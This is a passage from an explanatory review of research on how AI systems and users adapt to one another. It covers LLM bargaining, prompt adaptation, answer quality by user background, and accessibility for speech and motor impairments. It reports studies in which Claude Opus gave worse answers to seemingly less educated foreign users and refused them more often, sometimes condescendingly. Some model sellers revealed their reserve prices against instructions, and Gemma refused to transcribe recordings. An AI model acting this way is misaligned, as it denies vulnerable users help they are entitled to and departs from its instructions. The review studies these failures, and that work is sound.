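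Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding partners could exploit the models' generosity. This is plausible, but each group contained only one kind of player, so no model faced a person or a statistical agent.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations over the price of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more, so any price in between would suit both. Four OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared them with people given the same task. They also calculated a rigidity index from 0 to 1, which is low when a negotiator concedes steadily and high when the concessions come in a short burst.

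| Negotiator | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| **GPT-4.1-nano** | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| **o4-mini** | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

The GPT-4.1-mini buyer paid $225,000, the best price a buyer could get, although Shah and colleagues describe it as over-compliant because its rigidity index was almost zero. The GPT-4o-mini seller scored as the most rigid negotiator in the table but got the worst price a seller could accept. The index measures when concessions happen, not how large they are, so a seller who concedes everything at once can score as rigid. The prices are better evidence of who yielded, and in these negotiations the sellers did. Some sellers also revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their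 instructions.

The models adjusted poorly to bargaining power too. When Shah and colleagues gave the seller a strong alternative buyer, GPT-4o-mini still sold for $225,000.

Knowing more about the other side may even lead a model to concede more. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. They varied which side received a ranked list of the other's priorities and ran 100 negotiations for each condition. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood what the other side wanted. They often used that knowledge to accommodate the other side without getting something they valued in return.

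Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied how compromise develops. Two players each chose one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering larger rewards but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. The researchers compared 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B and prompted to be cautious, neutral or bold, with 764 people who had done the same task.

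Both people and agents moved towards their partners. Among people, the bolder partner moved further, while among agents the more cautious one did. People also tended to move towards a partner who had moved towards them in the previous round (coefficient −0.147, where a negative value means moving to meet the other). For agents, the coefficient was −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

An agent can therefore compromise about as much as humans do on average, even when its concessions barely depend on its partner's last move. A rigid partner could benefit from this, since the agent would keep conceding even if the partner never did. Okada and colleagues did not test this, and they studied only one model and only pairs of AI agents. All four studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may bargain differently.

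### Making concessions conditional, and what that costs

Godfather suggests one defence, yielding only to partners who also yield. Another is to cap how often the agent yields, whatever its partner does. In chicken, a partner gains by insisting only if the agent yields more than half the time. If the agent yields at random in 40% of rounds, its partner averages 2.0 by insisting and 2.1 by yielding.

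The table compares these rules over a long game of chicken, with the agent's average payoff first. It assumes that a partner who can give way will do whatever gives them the highest payoff.

| Agent's rule | Partner who can give way | Partner who can only insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Always gives way** | 1.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Gives way only after its partner has** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Gives way in 40% of rounds** | 3.3, 2.1 | 1.2, 2.0 |

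The conditional rule produces the highest total and an equal split when the partner can give way. It is also the harshest rule for a partner who can't, whose payoff drops from 3.5 to 1. The agent also loses 0.5 a round by pressuring a partner who cannot respond. The cap is less harsh on that partner, but it leaves a flexible partner with only 2.1 and gives the agent the larger share.

Conditional yielding can also fail with partners who can't work out the condition. Littman and Stone tested Godfather in a game where both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. Godfather averaged 2.81 with a learner that remembered its own last action, but 1.39 with a learner that had no memory and so could not connect the punishment with what it had done. Bully, which always cooperates in this game, averaged 2.85 with both. When interests are shared, steady leading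 can work better than threats. In chicken, though, the learner with no memory did unexpectedly well with Godfather.

An agent can limit the damage by resisting only briefly. Suppose 12 rounds of chicken remain and the partner has been insisting. The agent insists for two rounds. With probability p, the partner then starts giving way. Otherwise, the partner turns out to be unable to, and the agent gives way for the remaining ten rounds.

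The agent loses 1 point in total over the two clashes. If the partner changes, the agent gets 3 points a round instead of 1.5, a gain of 15 over the remaining ten rounds. Let p be the probability that the partner changes. Counting only its own payoff, the agent should resist whenever 15p > 1, or when p is above about 0.07.

The answer changes if the agent also counts its partner's payoff. Each clash lowers the combined payoff from 5 to 2, so the two clashes lose 6 points in total. If the partner changes, the combined payoff rises from 5 to 6, a gain of 10 over ten rounds. Resisting is worthwhile only if p is above 0.6. An agent that ignores its partner's losses will put pressure on many people who probably can't change in response.

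It may also be hard to get a language model to bargain this way. Cosentino and colleagues required their agents, before every offer, to name something to concede and something to ask for in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

An agent could exempt partners who are unable to reciprocate. But if it exempted everyone who kept refusing, it would again reward Bully and give flexible partners a reason to pretend that they can't change. The agent therefore needs other evidence of inability, such as the partner's own explanation or how they manage a different task. It could also accept a different concession, such as holding the door, which a partner who can't turn the table clockwise might still be able to do.

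## Novice users and systems that expect them to adapt

A novice and an AI assistant usually have the same goal, so neither gains by refusing to adapt to the other. The novice can still get poor results if the designers expected people to use the system in a particular way and nobody told the novice.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies a simple version of this problem, in which a robot has to learn what someone wants by watching them. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot, while a literal person just does the task. Milli and Dragan ask which kind the robot should assume it is watching when it can't tell.

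### Whether to assume that people are teaching

In one example, a robot watches a person choose between grass and pavement, and has to work out whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it's acceptable. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is acceptable, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that people are literal, lowers the probability to one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were acceptable.

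To see what each mistake costs, suppose the robot and the person both get 10 if the robot crosses acceptable grass, lose 20 if it crosses forbidden grass, and get 0 if it goes round. The robot can also ask first, which costs 2. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pedagogic robot goes round. The average payoffs are:

| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
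| **Pedagogic robot** | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Literal robot** | 4 | 3.5 |

With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does better because it never asks a needless question, but with a literal person it sometimes goes around grass it could have crossed.

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings can tie but never change order in any common-payoff game, meaning one in which both players always get the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be that payoff when the person follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. H₀ is the literal person's policy, and R₀ is the robot's best response to it. H₁ is the pedagogic person's policy, which does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₁ is the robot's best response to H₁. Then

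U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from a definition:

- With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- The literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because H₁ is no worse than H₀ with that robot.
- With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

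The literal robot's worst payoff is therefore never lower than the pedagogic robot's. But the pedagogic robot can still do better on average, as it does in the lawn example if more than half of all people are teaching.

The proof also depends on shared interests. A pedagogic person adapts to the robot by accounting for how it learns, and in a common-payoff game this can only help them both. In a game like chicken, a person could use knowledge of how the robot learns against it, as in the Bully strategy.

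Milli and Dragan tested the two assumptions on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible sets of rules. Some people only had to score points. Others knew that a second person would learn the rules from their path, and earned a bonus for that person's score too. Milli and Dragan had each robot infer the rules from the paths.

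As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were teaching, though not statistically significantly.

One reason is that not everyone taught the way the robot's model predicted. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a learner to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways too.

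A more realistic model, in which people mix teaching with simply doing the task, did not help the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse at inferring what they want. The experiment covers only one small game, but it suggests that designers should be cautious about relying on users to teach, even when users are trying to.

### Inexperience is not unwillingness

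Someone may not teach the robot because they lack the experience to know that it is learning, lack the skill to teach it, or lack adaptability and don't want to teach it. Experience is how much someone has used a system, and skill is how well they can get what they want from it.

A person using an image generator for the first time may adapt by rewriting their request after every disappointing picture. A designer who has used it for years may be rigid and always type the same five words. Someone else may rewrite constantly but get no closer to the picture they want because they lack skill.

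The three need different help. An example of a good request may be enough for the beginner, but it won't change the habits of a designer who has seen hundreds. It also won't help someone whose disability prevents them from making the change.

### How much of an upgrade depends on the user

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gain from a better model comes from people adapting to it. They ran two experiments with 3,750 participants, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. In the first experiment, in December 2023, people tried to copy a target image as closely as possible. In the second, in mid-2025, they designed a logo for an imaginary organisation.

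The researchers randomly gave each person one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. A third group used DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. Everyone had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

People using DALL-E 3 got better results than people using DALL-E 2, and they also wrote prompts that were about 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Any improvement over the original DALL-E 2 pictures came from the model, since the prompts hadn't changed. They then compared these new pictures with the ones DALL-E 3 made from its own users' prompts, which showed how much the users had contributed.

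| Task | Model's share of the gain | Users' share of the gain | Effect of hidden rewriting on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying an image** | 51% | 48% | 58% smaller |
| **Designing a logo** | 93% | 7% | 3% larger |

Adapting mattered much more when users had a precise target. In the logo task, the effect of users' adapting was too small to distinguish from zero. DALL-E 3 users' prompts did no better on DALL-E 2 than prompts written for DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could use it.

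Hidden rewriting is meant to shift the work of adapting from the user to the system. In the copying task, GPT-4 often added details missing from the target image, and people could not correct for these additions because they did not know about them. Jahani and colleagues describe rewriting as a modest improvement in the logo task, but their 95% confidence interval runs from a 5.6% loss to a 12.1% gain. A system that rewrites requests needs to know what the user is trying to achieve. It could also show the new wording and let the user reject it.

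These image generators are old, and neither remembered a person's earlier prompts. Current assistants can keep track of a conversation and ask what the user meant, so the users' share may be quite different now. The logo scores are also uncertain because they came from about 21 million comparisons by a small language model, and human judges often disagreed about which logo was better.

The experiments also provide little evidence about rigid users. Jahani and colleagues excluded 376 of the 4,126 people they recruited, mostly for writing fewer than ten prompts or not finishing the survey. They also excluded the 47 people who entered the same prompt five or more times in a row. Repeating a prompt can be sensible, since the model produces a different picture each time, but this group probably included some of the least adaptable users. The remaining participants were willing to keep trying for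 25 minutes with a bonus at stake.

### Who gains most from a better model

In both experiments, the upgrade helped most at the bottom of the range of results. In the copying task, the estimated gain in similarity to the target was about 0.022 at the bottom and 0.010 at the top. Most of the clear evidence that the gap narrowed concerned the part of the gain due to the model. The part due to users showed no statistically significant pattern. The ranking is by result, so it does not show that inexperienced people gained most, since a poor picture could come from a beginner, an unskilled regular user or somebody who was not trying.

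Jahani and colleagues use a formula to explain who should gain. The quality of a result is

1 − e^(−θsx),

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompting. Each unit of effort costs the user k. The effort that maximises quality minus cost is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs),

which gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs).

The 2025 version of the paper says that this best effort rises as the model improves, but that is true only when θs/k is below e, or about 2.72. Above that point, a better model lets people get a good result with less effort, so they put in less. The researchers also assume that k is close to zero, which makes θs/k large and puts most users in the range where effort falls. The journal version says only that effort "may change".

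Suppose k is 0.01 and an upgrade doubles θ from 0.4 to 0.8. One user has a skill of 0.25 and another has a skill of 1.

| | Old model | New model, same effort | New model, new best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less skilled user's effort** | 23.0 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| **More skilled user's effort** | 9.2 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| **Less skilled user's quality** | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| **More skilled user's quality** | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
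| **Gap in quality** | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.038 |

Both users put in less effort after the upgrade, which reduces the gain. In the copying experiment, people wrote longer prompts, and their adaptation increased the gain. The formula can match that result only if θs/k is below e, but then k isn't tiny and no user would choose a quality above about 0.63.

The paper draws three conclusions about inequality from the formula, and its appendix shows that each holds under a different condition. A better model narrows the gap overall whenever people find any effort worthwhile. If effort stays fixed, a better model narrows the gap only when θs/k is above e. Letting people adjust their effort widens the gap again only when θs/k is above e², or about 7.4.

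Where that last condition holds, users adjust by trying less, and the gap widens because less skilled users lose more quality when they do. Jahani and colleagues instead describe the best users as moving further ahead. Neither experiment found a significant widening from user adaptation, so this work gives little reason to conclude that adaptation itself makes results more unequal.

The researchers also give a formula for open-ended tasks, in which effort always rises when the model improves. The users' share of a small improvement is k/(θ + s), which is tiny when k is tiny. This formula fits the logo experiment better.

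The main formula still helps separate skill from reluctance. Someone with half the skill gets the same quality as someone who is twice as averse to effort, but works twice as hard. A service that measures only results can't distinguish the two. If it also measured how much people rewrite their prompts, it could offer instruction to those who try hard and get poor results, and an easier way to use the system to those who stop early. The less skilled user in the table also has the larger adaptation burden, putting 2.5 times as much effort into the old model for a worse result.

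If an AI widened the gap between users, the results alone wouldn't show why. Suppose an AI tutor raised maths scores most for the students who were already strongest. Being good at maths is different from being good at using a tutor or willing to adapt to one. The stronger students might have asked better questions, used the tutor more or been readier for the material.

### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

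Some models give people worse answers to the same question because of who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question and compared the answers with those the models gave without one.

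In one test, the biographies came in pairs with the same hobbies and similar language but different levels of education. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| **Claude Opus** | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
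| **Llama 3-8B** | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so the irrelevant text itself may explain much of its drop. GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, though it did slightly worse for less educated users in some other tests.

Across the experiments, Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It would not tell a man from a Russian village which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but it answered the same question correctly without the biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

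Such users could not solve this problem by writing better questions, because the questions were already identical, so they would have to hide who they were. But the biographies were exaggerated, as the researchers acknowledge, and people seldom introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. The conference version appeared in March 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test with several later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They found that putting a description of the user, again artificial, before a factual question could lead a model to a wrong answer, even though the right one did not depend on who was asking.

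Newer studies have varied how people write instead of how they describe themselves. Jin, Hu and colleagues reported a much smaller gap for GPT-5.4-mini in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They had another model rewrite medical exam questions in the style of people with different levels of literacy, keeping all the clinical facts. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% correctly in the low-literacy style and 83.4% when the original questions came with expert reasoning instructions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

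When a language model first rewrote every question into a standard form, no significant difference remained. The gap was small to begin with, so this is weak evidence that the rewriting removed it. Real patients may also leave out symptoms that a doctor would mention, which rewriting can't supply.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on everyday writing tasks. They had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English of varying quality, and scored each request from 1 to 4 on features such as vocabulary and spelling. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised answers.

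A one-point improvement in a single feature of a request was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Going from the worst score to the best would add 0.12 to 0.42 points, while using a model ten times as large added about 0.21. Some of the difference may come from information missing from the weaker requests, because the study also scored how well each request developed its ideas. Among requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers, while better content, vocabulary and spelling were still associated with better ones.

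Zhou and colleagues measured only the first answer. They point out that someone who gets a poor answer has to spend more time and effort correcting it. Even if that person eventually gets as good a result as a fluent speaker, they have to adapt more to get it. People who give up also leave less feedback for later training.

More capable models may not remove the problem. *DischargeSim* (2025) simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital and found that most of the models tested, which included GPT-5-mini, gave better responses to patients with high health literacy. The gap tended to be wider for larger models, although the correlation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). In the image experiments, by contrast, a better model narrowed the gap.

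### When the same answer serves people unequally

Ignoring everything about the user can also harm vulnerable people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. A language model rated the safety of the answers 5 out of 7 on average when it had no information about the user. The rating fell to 3 when it judged the same answers for highly vulnerable users, such as someone with low income, heavy debt and little support.

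The researchers then added personal details to the questions. Neither the details people said they would disclose nor those professionals thought most relevant fully closed the gap. A service that waits for users to explain their circumstances may therefore still give unsafe advice to the people most at risk. However, the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against a large set of human ratings, and a judge that reads about someone's vulnerability may become too cautious.

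These findings are compatible with those on education. As Akpinar and colleagues argue, an AI can reasonably adjust its wording to the user but should keep the facts the same. The bomb question has one right answer whoever asks it. Whether someone should take out a loan depends on their income, so the AI may need to ask about it.

An assistant can also accept imperfect language without requiring users to improve it. Teng and Choo (2026), in *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, interviewed seven migrant care workers in Singapore who tried a chatbot for emotional support. Four said they could communicate with it effectively despite limited English, often in short or broken sentences. One had trouble with the vocabulary in its replies, so she still had to adapt when reading, even though the chatbot could handle her writing.

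## Users who cannot adapt because of disability

A novice can usually learn to give a system the input it needs, but some disabled people can't, however long they practise. This makes them rigid partners, though not by choice. Being unable to change may help a partner in a game like chicken, but it doesn't help someone whose speech a voice assistant can't recognise.

### Moving the adjustment to the system

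A touchscreen on a wall at the University of Washington told visitors to "just touch the screen". Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ability-Based Design* that this requires reading the instruction, raising an arm, extending one finger, landing it on the right spot, holding it steady and lifting it without sliding. They call such requirements ability assumptions. People who can't meet them have usually had to do all the adapting themselves, for example by typing with a stick held in the mouth because the keyboard works the same way for everyone.

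Ability-based design makes the system responsible for adapting to the user. Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues set out the approach in a 2011 paper called *Ability-Based Design*. A 2018 paper with the same title has seven principles, the first three of which are required.

| Principle | What it asks of designers |
|---|---|
| **Ability** | Start from what people can do in their situation, not from what they can't |
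| **Accountability** | When people get poor results, change the system and leave the users as they are |
| **Availability** | Use parts and software that people can afford and obtain |
| **Adaptability** | Let the interface adjust itself, or let people adjust it |
| **Transparency** | Let people inspect, test, override and undo any adjustment |
| **Performance** | Measure or predict how well each person does, and fit the system to them |
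| **Context** | Allow for the person's surroundings, such as noise, cold or a moving bus |

Accountability in effect means that only the system adapts. The 2011 paper argues that, ideally, nobody should have to change their body, knowledge or behaviour to use a system. People can still choose to learn, but the designer can't count on it.

Designing for an average user does not solve the problem, because there may be no such person. After the Second World War, the US Air Force measured 4,063 pilots to build a cockpit for the average one. Gilbert Daniels, a scientist, found that none of the pilots was close to average on all ten of the most important measurements. Crashes declined only after the Air Force built cockpits that pilots could adjust.

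*Characterizing "Motor Ability" for Ability-Based Design*, a 2024 review, argues that accounts of ability-based design never settle what an ability is or how to measure one. A designer who follows the performance principle therefore has to choose a measure, and a poor choice could fit the system to the wrong thing.

### Reasonable accommodation and its limit

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* makes a similar idea a legal duty. States that join it must ensure "reasonable accommodation", meaning the changes a disabled person needs in a particular case to exercise their rights on an equal basis with others. Refusing such a change counts as discrimination, and states must act against discrimination by private companies as well as public bodies. The duty does not cover changes that would impose "a disproportionate or undue burden" on whoever has to make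 them.

The committee that monitors the Convention interprets this limit narrowly in *General comment No. 6 (2018) on equality and non-discrimination*. A change is "reasonable" if it works for the person. Cost matters only at the next step, when the provider may argue that the burden is too great. The provider has to prove this, and the assessment covers the assets of the whole organisation, not just one department. The committee also says that disabled people should not have to pay for the change.

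The Convention also sets a separate duty of accessibility that applies before anyone asks for it. States can fulfil this duty gradually, but the committee does not accept undue burden as an excuse.

Suppose a bank replaces its telephone staff with a voice assistant. Choosing one that understands a wide range of speech would be a matter of accessibility. If the assistant still can't understand one customer, letting that customer talk to a person would be an accommodation, and the bank could refuse only by proving that this would be an undue burden on the bank as a whole.

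The principle of accountability has no such limit, but nobody can enforce it. The Convention's limit also concerns only the burden on the provider. The definition does not mention the customer's burden of adapting, such as having to repeat every sentence four times, though that burden can show that an accommodation isn't working.

### Speech recognition by severity

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Many people with dysarthria cannot speak more clearly on request. Some also can't easily type, so voice control may be their best or only way to use a computer.

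In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings from eight people. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It is usually below 5% for typical speech.

| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Best service's error rate | Worst service's error rate |
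|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| **Moderate** | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| **Severe** | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Most speech recognition services handled mild dysarthria about as well as typical speech. With severe dysarthria, even the best service made roughly one error for every two words. But the severity label is a poor predictor of any one person's error rate. Averaged over the services, the rate was 49% for one speaker in the severe group and 78% for another.

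Eight speakers is a very small sample. The tests took place in September 2025, so newer services may do better. Alsayegh and Masood also left out recordings of one or two words, the length of many voice commands.

### What retraining and personalisation gain

Retraining a speech recognition model can reduce its errors without any effort from the person who will use it. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) used 11,218 recordings from 437 people. They retrained a model called Voxtral-Small on some of the speakers and tested it on the others. Its error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%, and a smaller model's fell from 30.2% to 20.4%.

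Personalisation uses recordings of the individual user. Moure and colleagues cite a 2025 system that reached an error rate of about 5% after receiving a few examples of the same person's speech. That system was tested on different recordings, so comparing its error rate with 6.7% is weak evidence of which method is better. Personalisation also means the user has more adapting to do, because they have to make the recordings, and speaking may be tiring for the people who need the system most.

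These averages are weak evidence about severe dysarthria. About two-thirds of the data came from people with Parkinson's disease, and only 21 recordings came from speakers with severe impairment. Even if the average error were halved, those speakers could still have a system they can't use.

Moure and colleagues also tested whether ten models transcribed speech better when given the speaker's diagnosis and, in some tests, a clinician's ratings of features such as slow speech or a breathy voice. None of the models made meaningful use of the information, and several did worse with it. Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings when it had the clinical details, compared with 2.4% without them. It often treated the recorded words as a request to itself and declined to carry it out, as it did with 52% of commands meant for a digital assistant.

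Retraining with clinical descriptions removed the harm but barely improved accuracy on average. Voxtral-Small's error rate was 6.6% with a description and 6.7% without, and the retrained model did equally well when given someone else's description.

The descriptions did appear to help with the hardest recordings, where they lowered the error rate by about 12 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers defined the hardest recordings, which were those on which the model without descriptions had done worst. Some of its mistakes were probably bad luck, so almost any other version of the model would do better on those recordings and slightly worse on the easy ones, as the researchers found.

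### Stuttering, and how people change their speech

*STEAMROLLER* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for people who stutter, lists five forms of stuttering: blocks, in which no sound comes out; drawn-out sounds; repeated sounds; repeated words or phrases; and interjections such as "um". Different forms can cause different errors. For example, a system can treat a block as the end of a sentence, or a repeated sound as an extra word. A single error rate for stuttered speech would therefore not show which forms a system can handle.

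Some evidence suggests that speech recognisers have more trouble with interruptions within words than between them. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports that a recogniser accurately transcribed 73% to 78% of repeated or broken-off phrases, but only 30% to 56% of repeated or broken-off words and parts of words. These figures are for hesitations in spontaneous speech, not for stuttering by severity. The number of hesitations was also a poor guide to a speaker's results. The person who hesitated most had about an average number of errors, while the person who hesitated second most, mostly by breaking off or repeating words, had the most errors.

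It is sometimes fine for a transcript to leave out a repetition. Someone who says "p-p-play the news" wants the system to act on "play the news", although a researcher studying stuttering would want every sound. But a system that smooths out speech can change the speaker's meaning. Moure and colleagues warn that this is especially serious for people who rely on a device to speak for them.

Retraining speech recognisers may also help people who stutter. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) retrained the Whisper recogniser on artificially generated stuttering, and it then made fewer errors on both stuttered and fluent speech. Training on stuttered and fluent speech together worked less well. Artificial stuttering may be easier to recognise than real stuttering, so it is uncertain how much people who stutter would benefit.

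Until speech recognition improves, users have to work around its errors. Someone who stutters may replace a difficult word with an easier one, but can't do this with a name or with the fixed phrase that wakes a voice assistant. A person with dysarthria may repeat a command, shorten it, or ask someone else to say it. Alsayegh and Masood write that many dysarthric speakers must either change their speech, which they may be unable to do, or give up voice control. A log of successful commands would not show the extra attempts or the people who gave up.

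### Pointing devices that adjust to the user

Studies of computer pointing give clearer evidence that having the system adapt instead of the user can work, although the main ones are more than fifteen years old. SUPPLE, a program described in both papers on ability-based design, first has a person point, click, drag and choose from lists. It then predicts how quickly that person could use different layouts and generates the fastest one. In a 2008 study, people with motor impairments were 26% faster and 73% more accurate with SUPPLE's layouts than with the standard ones. The layouts closed more than 60% of the performance gap between them and people without motor impairments.

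The Angle Mouse adjusts the cursor's speed during normal use, with no test beforehand. People with motor impairments often move the cursor quickly towards a target with reasonable accuracy, then struggle with the small corrections at the end, which send the cursor in widely differing directions. When the software detects this, it slows the cursor down, which has the same effect as making the target larger. In tests, people with motor impairments were about 18% more accurate than with the standard Windows settings. The performance of people without impairments did not change significantly, because their movements seldom triggered the adjustment.

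The Angle Mouse therefore helps one group without requiring anything of another. That won't always be possible. For example, a voice assistant that waits longer for everybody to finish speaking would help people who stutter but slow down everyone else.

### When the user and the decoder both learn

A brain-computer interface lets a person move a cursor or operate a device using brain signals, often recorded by electrodes on the scalp. A program called a decoder turns the signals into movements. It must learn which signals match which intention, while the user learns which thoughts produce the movement they want. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the person and the system learn from each other. Some interfaces also detect the brain's response to a mistake and use it to correct the system's actions.

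How fast the decoder should learn depends on the user, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the cursor moves 40 degrees to one side of where the user wants it to go. After each attempt, the user corrects a fraction u of the error by changing what they do, and the decoder corrects a fraction d by changing how it reads the signals. The remaining error is the previous error multiplied by 1 − u − d. A negative error means the cursor misses on the other side.

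| User corrects (u) | Decoder corrects (d) | After one attempt | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| **0** | 0.5 | 20° | 10° | 5° |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| **0.9** | 0.9 | −32° | 26° | −20° |

A user who can't adapt never gains control with a fixed decoder, but an adapting decoder can make all the adjustments for that user. If the user adapts too, and both correct nearly the whole error at once, they overshoot, much like the table-carrying pairs who kept swapping plans. A decoder that learns fast enough for a user who can't adapt may therefore learn too fast for one who can.

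Users can also fail to gain control for reasons that the calculation leaves out. If the recorded signals for "left" and "right" look the same, adjusting the decoder can't separate them. Signals also change as people tire, so a decoder set up in the morning may work badly by the afternoon. A decoder that starts out nearly random gives the user little to learn from, since the cursor's movements don't show which thoughts worked.

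The principle of accountability is hard to follow strictly because some users have to learn something before any decoder can help them. The designer can still keep that learning to a minimum and, if a user fails to gain control, try a different signal or device before blaming the user.

### Help that depends on knowing what to ask

People can tell a conversational assistant what they need, which seems to avoid these problems, but they have to know what to ask for. In *Touching or Chatting*, He, McCracken and colleagues (2026) studied this with 12 blind and low-vision people who were learning to understand two complex kinds of chart, clustered heatmaps and violin plots. A clustered heatmap is a grid of shaded cells with similar rows and columns grouped together. A violin plot has an outline that is widest where the most data points lie.

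Each person learned both kinds of chart with a written explanation and a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. For one kind, they also had a 3D-printed chart to touch. They then used the chatbot to explore new data in the same kind of chart, without a printed version.

Participants said the chatbot was more useful once they understood how a chart worked. One warned that "if you don't know what questions [to ask], you're gonna be lost." Another had to think hard about how to word a question so the chatbot would understand what she was looking for. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the chatbot's help at 4.75 for exploring new data but 4.00 for learning a new kind of chart.

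Eleven of the 12 participants preferred to learn with the printed chart, and many said it helped them later, but the test results do not support this. Participants correctly answered 30% of questions about how the chart worked after using the printed version, compared with 32% without it. Their understanding of the new data was the same in both conditions. They made slightly more good observations about the data after using the printed chart (50% against 44%), but with so few people this could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence about what people found difficult, but weak evidence that touching a chart first solves the problem.

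The difficulty is partly inexperience, which a sighted beginner would share. But the beginner can look at the chart and ask about whatever seems odd, whereas a blind person may have only the words they have received so far. The participants were also probably better at asking than most people would be, since they all worked or studied and had used AI tools before.

The chatbot's instructions may have added to the difficulty. By default it answered from general knowledge, and it consulted the chart or its data only when someone asked it to or a question clearly required it. A different chatbot could begin by describing the chart's layout and listing a few things the chart can show. The researchers did provide three sample questions in the practice stage, which shifts some of the work of thinking up questions from the user to the designer.

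### Asking about a need or inferring it

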